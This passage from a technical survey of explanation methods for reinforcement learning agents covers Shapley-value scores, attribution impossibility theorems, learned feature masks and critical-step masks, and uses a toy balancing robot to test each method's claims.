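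| Shapley, zeros | 0.389, 0.389, 0.209 | 0.744, 0, 0.242 |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.438, 0.438, 0.111 | 0.946, 0, 0.041 |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.473, 0.473, 0.041 | 0.473, 0.473, 0.041 |

Conditional removal explains the behaviour, which both policies share, while the other methods explain the network. The rate's score also falls when replacement values come from the robot's own experience. In this example, the robot is never upright and its tilt alone nearly determines the command.

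The SHAP software uses marginal removal. Beechey and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier studies that used it on reinforcement learning agents therefore implicitly assumed the features were independent. This is a poor assumption for a robot's linked sensors if the aim is to explain behaviour.

### The games for torque and return

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. It treats each explanation as a game in which the features are the players and v(C) is the payoff when only the features in C are known. For continuous actions, the payoff is the Gaussian mean μ under conditional removal:

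v(C) = E[μ(S) | S_C = s_C]

The average is over the states the agent visits when it follows its policy. If we take the balancing robot's noise-free command as μ, the last row of the table contains its SVERL scores.

Beechey and colleagues considered two other ways to hide features. One was to train a new policy for each set of known features, but each would solve a different problem and might not resemble the original. The other was to feed the original policy a special value that means "unknown", but it would not have learned to treat the value that way in training. They supported the conditional average by proving that it has a lower expected squared error from the original mean than any other function of the known features.

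Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four of the following axioms. Efficiency is the same as completeness, except that the mean action when no features are known replaces the baseline's output. Linearity means the same as it does for IG. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set, and nullity requires a score of zero for a feature that adds nothing to any set.

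The axioms determine how to divide a given payoff but not which payoff to use, so the marginal and conditional scores both satisfy all of them. Nullity requires a zero score only for a sensor that never affects the payoff. Under conditional removal, a sensor that the network doesn't use can affect the payoff and receive a nonzero score, as the distance on the road sign did.

A separate game is used to explain the return. In it, the agent acts on partial information only in the state being explained. For continuous actions, the paper suggests drawing the agent's action in that state from a Gaussian with mean v(C), but leaves the details to future work. A robot's sensors rarely give exactly the same readings twice, so this would hide a sensor for only one time step. If the policy can correct one bad torque at the next step, every sensor may score close to zero for the return, although the robot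 would fall over if any of them stayed hidden.

### The cost of Shapley values

Three features give only eight sets to evaluate, but 17 give 131,072, and each set requires an average over states. The computation needed to explain one state exactly therefore grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states averaged over, where n is the number of features.

FastSVERL, the approximation by Beechey and Şimşek, uses two trained networks. The first estimates v(C). It receives a visited state in which a random selection of features has been overwritten with an impossible value, and learns to predict the policy's action probability in the full state. Different full states can look the same after the overwriting, so the network's best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional payoff.

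The second network outputs a score for every feature at once. Because Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, the network is trained on randomly drawn sets C to make the scores of the features in C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. A final correction divides any gap between the sum of all the scores and the correct total equally among the features. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the network.

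Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, which had eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which allows typical errors of up to 0.1. Errors that size would be large for a probability. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the first network took about 1.2 million training updates to converge and the second about 0.7 million. The numbers were similar for 24 and 30 features. Nobody could compute exact scores at this size, so the test showed that training converges in a manageable number of updates but could not check whether the scores are right. Explaining the return requires another network that estimates returns under every possible choice of hidden features.

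A variant omits the first network. Each time it estimates v(C), it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output for that state. The estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. On the small game, the variant halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact payoffs.

This shortcut is hard to use for a robot because its state space is continuous, and recorded experience covers such spaces only sparsely. Two recorded moments almost never share exactly the same joint angle, so there is usually no matching state to draw. Beechey and Şimşek name this as an open challenge and suggest learning a model of which states the agent visits. Errors in that model would then affect the scores, much like errors in the generative models that keep IG's path realistic.

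### The impossibility theorems

Even with exact scores, an engineer cannot in general conclude from a positive score for the tilt rate that a higher rate would raise the torque, or from a score near zero that the policy ignores the sensor. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom above. If F is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. IG and SHAP with marginal removal have both properties.

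The problem arises even for a policy with a single input. Let the baseline be 0 and the observation 1. Policy A outputs 0.5x. Policy B rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 0.5 between the baseline and the observation, so completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both. But increasing the input slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The proof builds such functions for any score and any local behaviour, and uses linearity to add more features without affecting the first.

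The theorem has two main conditions:

- The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A zero baseline meets this condition if the question concerns tilts between 0.9 and 1.1.
- The possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

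Now suppose that a user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two local behaviours a model has. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

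This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the functions in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the networks was a control policy, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in robots.

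For the balancing robot, Integrated Gradients with the baseline (−1, −1, 2) gave the rate a negative score, even though a higher rate always raises the command.

The theorem doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values such as SVERL's, because they aren't linear in the required sense. For the target 2 × tilt + rate, they give half of the tilt's credit to the second sensor, which isn't in the formula. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to future work.

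The theorem also leaves room for methods that address the user's question directly. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output will respond. For larger changes, one can try many values of the feature and look at the output. Suppose that the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and that we want to detect a response of size ε within a range δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a response with a probability of at least

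1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features require about 20,000 trials. This is still practical for a small policy network, but varying all 17 inputs of a walking robot together would take millions of trials.

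## Learned masks over observation features

A learned mask comes from a search for the smallest set of observation features from which the policy still produces nearly the same action. Shapley values instead average over every combination of features.

Each feature sᵢ gets a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the feature, a weight of 0 swaps it for a replacement value rᵢ, and a weight in between mixes the two. The policy then receives

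s̃ᵢ = mᵢsᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)rᵢ

For a continuous action, the search minimises the loss

L(m) = ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖² + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

where π(s) is the action with the noise switched off. The first term is the squared action error, added up over all motors. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ is the price of keeping one feature.

If the policy outputs probabilities for a list of actions, the first term must compare two distributions. Common choices are the cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by 2σ², so minimising it is the same as minimising the squared error in the mean with a different λ. If the network also outputs σ, the divergence is also sensitive to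 features that affect only the action's variability.

### One observation, two penalties

The balancing robot has only eight masks with weights of 0 or 1, so we can check them all. At the observation (1, 1, 0.5), with zeros as replacement values, they give these losses:

| Inputs kept | Action | Squared error | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
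| Rate | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.285 |
| One tilt reading | 0.762 | 0.0506 | **0.151** | 0.0606 |
| One tilt reading and rate | 0.905 | 0.0066 | 0.207 | 0.0266 |
| Both tilt readings | 0.964 | 0.0005 | 0.201 | **0.0205** |
| All three | 0.987 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.0300 |

The best mask keeps one tilt reading with a penalty of 0.1, but keeps both and drops the rate when the penalty is 0.01. The policy and the observation are the same in both cases, so the penalty alone determines whether the mask keeps the second tilt reading. Below about 0.0005 the best mask keeps every feature, and above about 0.92 it keeps none.

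At a penalty of 0.1, two masks in the table also tie for best, because the first and second tilt readings are interchangeable. A program that reports only one mask will choose between them for reasons unrelated to the robot, and a reader may conclude that the policy ignores the other tilt reading. IG and Shapley values avoid this by giving both sensors equal scores.

An image has too many possible masks to check them all, so in practice the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts them. These soft masks make the ambiguity worse. At λ = 0.1, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.143 when the weights on the two tilt readings add up to 1.18, however that total is split. One run could produce weights of 1 and 0.18, and another 0.59 and 0.59.

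### A separate mask for each input

Fong and Vedaldi introduced the approach for image classifiers in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). They fitted a new mask to each image and penalized the sum of its weights. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced Dynamask, which was developed for networks that take time series as input. Dynamask fits one weight to each feature at each time step, which would mean 850 weights for a policy that receives the last 50 readings of 17 sensors.

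Dynamask replaces a reading with a value computed from the same feature at neighbouring times, such as a moving average. This gives more realistic inputs than zeros, but it can hide the policy's dependence on a feature. If the robot's tilt stays at 1 throughout the window, its moving average is also 1, so replacing the reading changes nothing. The mask then drops the tilt even if the policy depends on it.

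Dynamask also uses a different penalty, for which the user chooses the fraction a of the weights that should be 1. The method sorts the weights and penalises their squared distance from a list in which that fraction is 1 and the rest are 0. This pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 and makes masks of different sizes easier to compare. The user can then look for the smallest mask whose error stays below a tolerance ε, which Crabbé and van der Schaar call the extremal mask. For the robot, this mask keeps one tilt reading when the tolerance on the squared error is 0.1 and two inputs when it is 0.01. The choice of ε still affects the result, but an engineer may know how much torque error is harmless and can use that to set it, which is not possible with λ.

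Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a formula that adds up the squares of a few known inputs. They measured recall, the share of relevant inputs that a method highlights, averaged over different cut-offs for highlighting. When few features mattered, Dynamask scored 0.58 and IG 0.14. But with a zero baseline, IG separates relevant inputs from the rest perfectly, because it gives each relevant input its own square and every other input exactly zero. Its recall is low because small squares fall below most cut-offs, so high recall on this test depends largely on giving relevant inputs weights close to 1.

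A test on a trained network is more informative, although the network classified artificial data and was not a control policy. Exactly one of three inputs mattered at each time step. With a cut-off of 0.5, Dynamask marked 32 per cent of the inputs as relevant and IG marked 87 per cent. On a measure that combines precision and recall across cut-offs, Dynamask scored 0.85 and IG 0.79.

### Training a network to produce masks

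Fitting a mask to each observation requires a new optimisation every time. The alternative is to train a second network that outputs the mask for any observation in a single pass. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed SSINet, a self-supervised interpretable network of this kind, for policies that act on images (*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*). They tested it on Atari games and on Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the policy receives a camera image and outputs a forward speed and a steering angle.

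They first trained the driving policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy network has a feature extractor, which compresses the image, and a smaller part that turns the result into an action. They then ran the policy and recorded 50,000 observation-action pairs.

In the second stage they froze the policy and attached a decoder to its feature extractor. The decoder expands the compressed image back to full size and outputs one weight per pixel. Multiplying the image by these weights gives the masked image, which goes into the frozen policy. The loss is half the squared difference between the policy's actions on the masked and original images, plus α times the sum of the pixel weights. Training changes only the decoder. Reusing the policy's feature extractor speeds up training and reduces the risk of overfitting.

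In the driving task, the masks kept the white edge line and the yellow dashed centre line. Shi and colleagues trained further masks with increasing penalties to rank the features. The masks kept nearby stretches of line at higher penalties than distant ones, and the inner edges of the lines at higher penalties than the outer edges. The balancing robot shows how such rankings can mislead. As the penalty rises, the mask drops the rate first and then one of the tilt sensors, so the remaining tilt sensor appears more important than its duplicate.

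They also let the policy drive with masked images. It earned a higher average return than the original policy on nine of ten maps, over 15 episodes per map, which they took as evidence that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest. The result is weaker evidence of fidelity because, if the difference isn't chance, the masks improved the driving and so did not reproduce the original policy's behaviour over a whole episode.

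TSCI, or temporal-spatial causal interpretation, applies a similar design to whole episodes. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain Atari agents with a memory. For each agent they recorded 10,000 episodes of 64 steps and minimised the discounted sum

Σₜ γᵗ [ D(π(s̃ₜ), π(sₜ)) + α |v(s̃ₜ) − v(sₜ)| ]

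together with a sparsity penalty. D is the ordinary Euclidean distance for continuous actions and the Wasserstein distance for discrete ones. The second term, which is optional, asks the mask to preserve the value estimate v as well. Including it mixes two targets.

When the agents played from masked observations, their behaviour stayed closer to the original, on average over seven episodes, with masks trained on whole episodes than with masks trained on single steps. The masks also gave more weight to recent frames than to older ones. The "causal" in the method's name refers to Granger causality, a statistical notion in which a cause helps to predict its effect. Such a link doesn't show how the policy would respond if someone changed the feature.

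Shi and colleagues wrote that TSCI could also handle lists of sensor readings. They left out MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot locomotion, because the agent in such tasks usually observes the full state at every step, so there is little to learn from analyzing its observations over time. The continuous version of the loss therefore went untested.

### VisionMask

An agent that chooses from a list of actions may find several of them almost equally attractive. VisionMask, by Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, uses this by producing one mask for each available action. Zuo and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in 2025. Training goes as follows:

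1. Run the frozen agent and record observations and chosen actions. The data sets contain between about 9,700 and 20,000 pairs per environment, with 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation and testing.
2. Feed an observation to an image-segmentation network, which outputs a mask for each of the K actions.
3. Use each mask to make two images. One keeps the highlighted pixels and fills the rest with replacement values. The other does the reverse.
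4. Feed all 2K images to the agent and compute the loss from its outputs.
5. Pass the gradient back through the frozen agent and update only the mask network.

The loss has three parts. An action term rewards the chosen action's mask for leading the agent to that action, and penalises the other masks if they lead it to the same action. A second term pushes the action probabilities to be nearly equal when the agent sees only the pixels that a mask left out. An area term penalises the gap between a mask's average weight and a chosen size. Zuo and colleagues wanted to allow empty masks for rejected actions, but their formula penalises masks that are smaller or larger than the chosen size.

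Equal probabilities are a questionable goal. For example, an agent in Super Mario Bros may run right whenever it sees nothing of interest. Pixels that contribute nothing would then still produce a clear preference, and the second term would push the mask to change. Like SARFA, the loss has no direct counterpart in continuous control, where there is no list of rejected actions.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments with discrete actions. Accuracy is the percentage of test observations for which the masked image leads to the same action as the original. Insertion is the average probability of the chosen action as they added pixels in order of importance. Higher is better for both. Explainer is an earlier mask network for image classifiers. The last columns show the best result from four methods that remove inputs: the blurring method of Greydanus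 and colleagues, SARFA, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and RISE (which covers the image with random masks).

| Environment | Accuracy: VisionMask | Explainer | Best of four | Insertion: VisionMask | Explainer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 92.2 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 49.0 | 38.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 41.2 | 33.1 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 34.3 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
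| MsPacman | 98.7 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 45.7 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| Highway | 98.1 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 25.6 |

VisionMask leads in every row. It also had the best deletion score in five of the six environments. This score measures how quickly the chosen action loses probability as the important pixels are removed. RISE did better in Super Mario Bros, with 18.9 against 20.4 (lower is better).

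VisionMask leads on accuracy because its training optimises almost exactly what accuracy measures. Greydanus and colleagues did not design their maps to serve as masks, so their low accuracy in Super Mario Bros., 16.9 per cent, is unsurprising. VisionMask's lead nearly vanishes in Highway, a motorway simulator in which the agent changes lane or speed. It beats SARFA there by 0.5 percentage points, or about ten of the 1,993 test observations, and the table gives no measure of random variation.

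In a separate study, 63 people looked at nine decisions with VisionMask's maps, and over 89 per cent found the maps helpful. The participants judged whether an explanation seemed reasonable and had no other method to compare it with. A map can seem reasonable without matching what the agent relied on. The chess study by Puri and colleagues was more demanding because its participants had to solve puzzles.

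### Masks that keep everything

Without a penalty, a mask with a weight of 1 everywhere is optimal. The policy receives the original observation, so the action error is zero, but the explanation is useless because every feature has the same weight. Zuo and colleagues report that Explainer tends towards such masks if nothing limits their area. RL-in-RL, another mask network, highlighted almost the entire screen of an Atari game when its designers set the penalty to zero.

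Every method here therefore includes a sparsity or area term. The size of the mask then depends on the user's choice as well as the policy. In Super Mario Bros, Zuo and colleagues set VisionMask's target area to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 95.9 per cent, so it was little help in choosing between masks of quite different sizes. Reporting results for several penalties at least shows which features' inclusion in the mask depends on that choice.

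A mask can also be too small. Suppose the robot leans forward while swinging back fast, at (1, 1, −2). The inputs cancel, so the command is zero. Replacing every input with zero gives the same command, so the empty mask has no error and no penalty. With those replacement values, none of the readings is needed to reproduce the command, but someone who reads the empty mask as a list of what influenced the policy would be badly misled.

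### Inputs the policy has never met

Replacing one tilt reading with zero creates an impossible observation, and zeroing pixels leaves black patches in an image. A small action error could then result from how the policy happens to react to such inputs.

Masking with zeros also cannot remove a feature that is already zero. In the Atari game Tennis, an important feature is black, so Shi and colleagues added a small value to every pixel to make that feature maskable. The balancing robot has the same problem when it is upright. Its tilt readings are zero, so their mask weights have no effect on the action and the penalty sets them to 0, even though the policy would give a different command if the robot were leaning.

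The usual remedy is to use more realistic replacement values. Zuo and colleagues compared four replacements for VisionMask on Super Mario Bros. The background colour gave an insertion score of 67.5, a blur 56.9, the average colour 54.5 and black 51.7. Black had the best deletion score, however, so the ranking depends on the measure. They also had to choose a suitable background for each game, which isn't possible for observations such as a list of joint angles, because they have no background.

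For sensor readings, the closest equivalent is conditional removal. The robot's second tilt reading is then filled in from the first, and the command is averaged over the rates the robot encounters. With the earlier rates of 0.5 and −0.5, one tilt reading alone reduces the squared error to 0.0017. At a penalty of 0.01, the best mask now keeps one tilt reading instead of two, with a loss of 0.0117. Realistic replacements remove the impossible observations, but the mask can still keep either sensor.

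### Masks that contain the answer

A mask network sees the whole observation, including the parts it hides, so it can pass on hidden information through its choice of weights. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed this for methods that jointly train a selector, which chooses the features, and a predictor, which produces the answer from them. The selector could, for instance, keep a pixel in the left corner for one answer and in the right corner for another. The predictor learns this code and predicts accurately, although neither pixel contains relevant information.

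SSINet, TSCI and VisionMask all keep the policy frozen, so it can't learn to read a code in the mask. This removes the easiest way for a mask to reproduce the command while misrepresenting which features matter, but other ways remain. For example, when the balancing robot is at (1, 1, −0.5), the inputs add up to 1.5 and the command is 0.905. The mask (0.75, 0.75, 0) gives the same sum and therefore the same command. It gives the rate no weight, but reproduces the rate's effect by shrinking both tilt readings. A mask restricted to 0 and 1 can only keep or drop each reading, so dropping only the rate raises the command to 0.964 and makes the error visible.

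Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a check that scores a selection with a separate predictor trained to work from any subset of the input, so the selector and predictor cannot learn a shared code. They also proposed REAL-X, an explanation method that trains the selector against such a predictor. They reported that EVAL-X detects encoded predictions, and they evaluated REAL-X numerically and with radiologists.

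For a control policy with discrete actions, the first network in FastSVERL could serve as the separate predictor. The resulting mask would explain the policy's behaviour rather than its network. The check would need binary masks, since fractional weights could still alter the readings the predictor receives.

### Preserving the reward instead of the action

All these methods treat a mask as good if the policy still takes the same action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that preserving the action explains the neural network, not the agent, because the agent is trained to maximize reward. A car that avoids an oncoming vehicle by moving 0.12 to the left may get the same reward as one that moves 0.15. A mask that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may keep details that make no difference to safe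 driving. Conversely, two agents may take the same action for different reasons, such as moving right to catch one ball or to avoid another.

Their method, RL-in-RL, trains a mask network to preserve the reward. The environment's reward function is usually unknown and has no usable gradient, so backpropagation from the reward to the mask is impossible. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the masking itself as a reinforcement learning task with the reward

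r̃ = −( R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(s̃)) )²

where R is the environment's original reward. The mask network earns the most when the masked action gets the same reward as the original action. PPO trains it, with the usual sparsity penalty. Each episode lasts a single step, so both actions start from the same state. A longer version compares the rewards over K steps, but only the first action uses the masked observation.

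In Duckietown, masks that preserved the action kept the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. RL-in-RL usually kept only the right white line, but kept the left one when no other line was in view. To find out which lines mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them from the simulator one at a time and let the original policy drive, averaging the return over 100 random seeds. The return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one.

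This is good evidence that the yellow line matters little for the return, since the policy had to drive without it. It also casts doubt on part of the earlier SSINet study. Shi and colleagues marked the right edge line and the yellow centre line by hand as the true relevant features, then scored masks by how well they covered these lines and removed the background.

Yang and colleagues' further claim, that attention to the yellow line is false, does not follow from their experiment. They trained a new policy on roads without the line, found that an action-preserving mask still highlighted it, and concluded that the mask was wrong because the policy had learned without the line. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training, and a yellow stripe on the road might well change its steering. Adding the stripe to recorded images and measuring the change in the action would test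 this directly.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the yellow line does influence the action. They compared the actions taken from masked and unmasked images on roads with different markings. The actions diverged more when the yellow line was missing and less when the road had two extra yellow lines. They took this to mean that the line helps the car locate itself precisely enough to repeat the same action. They also trained a version of RL-in-RL to preserve the action instead of the reward, and it highlighted the yellow line again, so the difference comes from the target, not the training algorithm.

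In Beechey and colleagues' terms, SSINet explains behaviour and RL-in-RL explains an outcome, so both masks can be right. Yang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that matching actions finds features that help users predict what the agent will do, while matching rewards finds features that are more like a safety boundary.

Matching rewards also has weaknesses. If a lane reward depends only on the distance from the centre, a car 10 centimetres too far left gets the same reward as one 10 centimetres too far right, so a mask that swaps one error for the other would count as perfect. Rare rewards are a bigger problem. In Pong, only 1.36 per cent of steps have a nonzero reward. At most other steps, every action gets the same immediate reward, so the empty mask is best. Yang and colleagues still obtained plausible masks for Pong and two similar games, perhaps because the network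 carries over what it learns from the few informative steps.

Comparing rewards over K steps helps with the delay, but the policy sees the full observation again from the second step onwards. A quick recovery can therefore hide a sensor's importance, as it can in SVERL's scores for the return.

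## Learned masks over time steps

Researchers also use "mask" for state-level methods, which select time steps instead of observation features. The selected steps are those where the agent's choice of action mattered for the return.

Suppose a one-legged robot hops across a room with a gap in the floor. It has one motor, and its policy is torque = tilt + knee angle. Because the policy is a sum, each reading's attribution from a zero baseline is the reading itself. The last column shows how much return the robot would lose on average if a random torque replaced its own at that step only.

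| Step | Moment | Tilt | Knee angle | Torque | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High above a flat floor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | Landing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | Take-off at the edge of the gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 4 | Past the finish line | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The attributions rank the two sensors within each step, while a time-step mask ranks only the steps. Adding up each step's attributions gives the order 1, 4, 2, 3, but ranking the steps by lost return puts take-off first and landing second, with the other two tied for last. Both rankings are correct, because the robot produces its largest torque at step 1 but the return doesn't depend on that torque.

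### StateMask

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second policy, called a mask network, to find the steps that matter. The mask network receives the same state as the agent and outputs 0 to let the agent's action go ahead or 1 to replace it with an action drawn uniformly at random from all available actions. A step's importance is the probability that the mask network outputs 0. The agent's policy stays frozen, and the method needs only a simulator and the ability to query the policy, not its weights or value function.

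Let J(π) be the agent's expected return and J(π_m) its expected return when the mask network intervenes. The objective is to

minimise |J(π_m) − J(π)|

A mask network that never replaces an action satisfies this objective perfectly, as does a feature mask that keeps every feature, but it marks every step as critical. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues require the average share of replaced actions to be at least a threshold c. In the training loss, this constraint becomes a bonus equal to a weight w times the probability of replacing an action.

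But they set w to zero in You-Shall-Not-Pass, Kick-And-Defend and Pendulum, the only three of their ten tasks with continuous actions. The loss then doesn't prevent the network from leaving every action unchanged. They report that in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, the choice of w hardly affected their fidelity scores, and that a positive w led to more replacements.

The absolute value also makes training harder. Raising the masked agent's return whenever it is too low and lowering it whenever it is too high might make it swing around the target. Cheng and colleagues instead maximise the masked return up to a limit of 2J(π) − J(π_old), where π_old is the masked agent before the update. If the original agent's return is 10 and the masked agent's is 8, the new return must lie between 8 and 12, so the gap cannot grow. The proof relies on conditions that the working algorithm, a variant of PPO,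 only approximates, but in their training curves the gap shrank steadily in all ten tasks.

The next table shows how well the masks preserved the return in the continuous tasks. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated humanoid tries to run past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a humanoid takes a penalty kick. A win earns 1 and a loss −1. Each figure is a mean over three repeats of 500 episodes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

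| Task | Action dimensions | Original return | Relative change with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17 | −0.13 (0.01) | 2.58% (0.12) |
| Kick-And-Defend | 17 | 0.13 (0.01) | 7.78% (0.20) |
| Pendulum | 1 | −144.16 (10.26) | 5.56% (0.33) |

In all three tasks, the change is about equal to or smaller than the standard deviation of the original return. A small change is meaningful only if the mask replaced many actions, since an empty mask would produce a change of 0 per cent. The average can also hide changes in individual episodes. If random actions turn some wins into losses and as many losses into wins, the average return may barely move. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within a single episode, where the effects of helpful and harmful steps can cancel out.

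In an example from Kick-And-Defend, StateMask gave the kick high importance and the ball's flight low importance. The low rating for the flight must be right, because the kicker can no longer influence the ball by then.

### RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value. They assume that in every state a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. Replacing actions can then never raise the expected return, so J(π_m) ≤ J(π), and minimising the gap is the same as maximising J(π_m). Ordinary PPO can do this. To prevent the empty mask, the mask network earns a bonus α for every action it replaces:

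R′ = R + α × (1 if the action is replaced, otherwise 0)

Ignoring effects on later steps, replacing an action increases the mask network's reward whenever the expected loss of return is smaller than the bonus α. For the hopping robot, the network replaces the actions at steps 1 and 4 when α is 0.1, and also the action at landing when α is 3. Like the sparsity penalty of a feature mask, α partly determines what counts as important. Cheng and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.01 and found little effect on fidelity. Over eight tasks, training took 16.8 per cent less time on average than with StateMask.

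The assumption can fail when the agent makes consistent mistakes, which are often what an engineer wants to find. If a robot always leans the wrong way at a certain point, a random torque is better. A network that maximises the return will replace the bad action and mark that time step as unimportant.

The StateMask study had already tested nearly the same design on half-trained or weak agents in four games. In Kick-And-Defend, the return changed by 7.53 per cent (standard deviation 0.65) with this simpler design, compared with 5.34 per cent (0.54) with StateMask. The simpler design also had poor fidelity scores, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to its tendency to ignore the steps that made the agent lose. This matters for RICE because RICE is meant to improve agents whose training has stalled.

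### EDGE

An earlier method doesn't intervene in the episode at all. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), recorded complete episodes and fitted a model that predicts the final reward from them. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, first summarises the states and actions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model based on similarity, then relates steps to one another and episodes to one another, and gives each step t a value fₜ. The last part is a linear regression:

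predicted return = Σₜ wₜ fₜ

The method uses each weight wₜ as the importance of step t. In the basic version, all episodes share the same weights, so step 40 has the same weight whether the robot is landing or in the air. Guo and colleagues also describe a variant with separate weights for each episode.

EDGE needs only recorded episodes, but a step can predict the return without affecting it. For example, once a walking robot is lying on the floor, its state strongly predicts a low return, even though no torque may be able to save the episode. StateMask would correctly treat those steps as unimportant, because random torques there don't change the return.

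### Randomising the critical steps

Guo and colleagues introduced a test that later studies adopted with small changes:

1. Take a recorded episode and let the explanation method pick its top K per cent of steps.
2. Find the longest unbroken run among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
4. Take random actions until the run ends.
5. Let the agent finish the episode and measure the change in the return.

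This is a closed-loop test, since the agent has to deal with whatever situation the random actions create. With d for the absolute change in return, d_max for the largest possible change, l for the length of the run and L for the length of the episode, the score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

StateMask and RICE use this form, in which higher values are better. EDGE reverses the sign, so lower is better. RICE uses the window of steps with the highest average importance instead of the longest run.

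The score measures the effect per randomised step. If random actions during 10 of 100 steps change the return by half the maximum, the score is log 5 = 1.61. Random actions during 2 of the 100 steps that change the return by a tenth of the maximum give the same score. A method that scatters its top steps produces short runs, which raise the score through its second term. The longest run may not contain the step the method ranks first.

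Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with four alternatives, all of which predict the return from recorded episodes. For one of them, a recurrent network explained with gradients, they tried the plain gradient, IG, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and three variants, then kept whichever had the best fidelity. These are gradients of the fitted return predictor, not of the policy, so a poor score may be due to the predictor. The three non-gradient alternatives were Rudder, which splits the predicted return among the steps, and two networks that learn weights for the steps, Attention RNN and Rationale Net. EDGE had the best fidelity in Pong and in both humanoid tasks.

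Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE, Value-max (which ranks steps by the value function) and LazyMDP (which uses the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value), but not with any gradient method. They tested 500 episodes per task, with K from 10 to 40 per cent and three random seeds. StateMask scored highest in all ten tasks, though they show the scores only as bar charts, without listing the values. RICE scored about the same as StateMask, and both beat a random choice of steps.

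StateMask and RICE have an advantage here, as VisionMask does in its accuracy test, because their mask networks learn where random actions lower the return. EDGE and the value-based methods don't train on random replacements. The results show that StateMask predicts the effect of random actions well, but they don't establish that it explains the agent best.

### Repairing and retraining agents

The studies report numerical results for using critical steps to repair a weak policy. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games with random actions at the critical steps, stored the actions that led to a win, and had the agent look them up in later games. Cheng and colleagues instead continued training from the critical steps. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs.

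| Repair method | Source of critical steps | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
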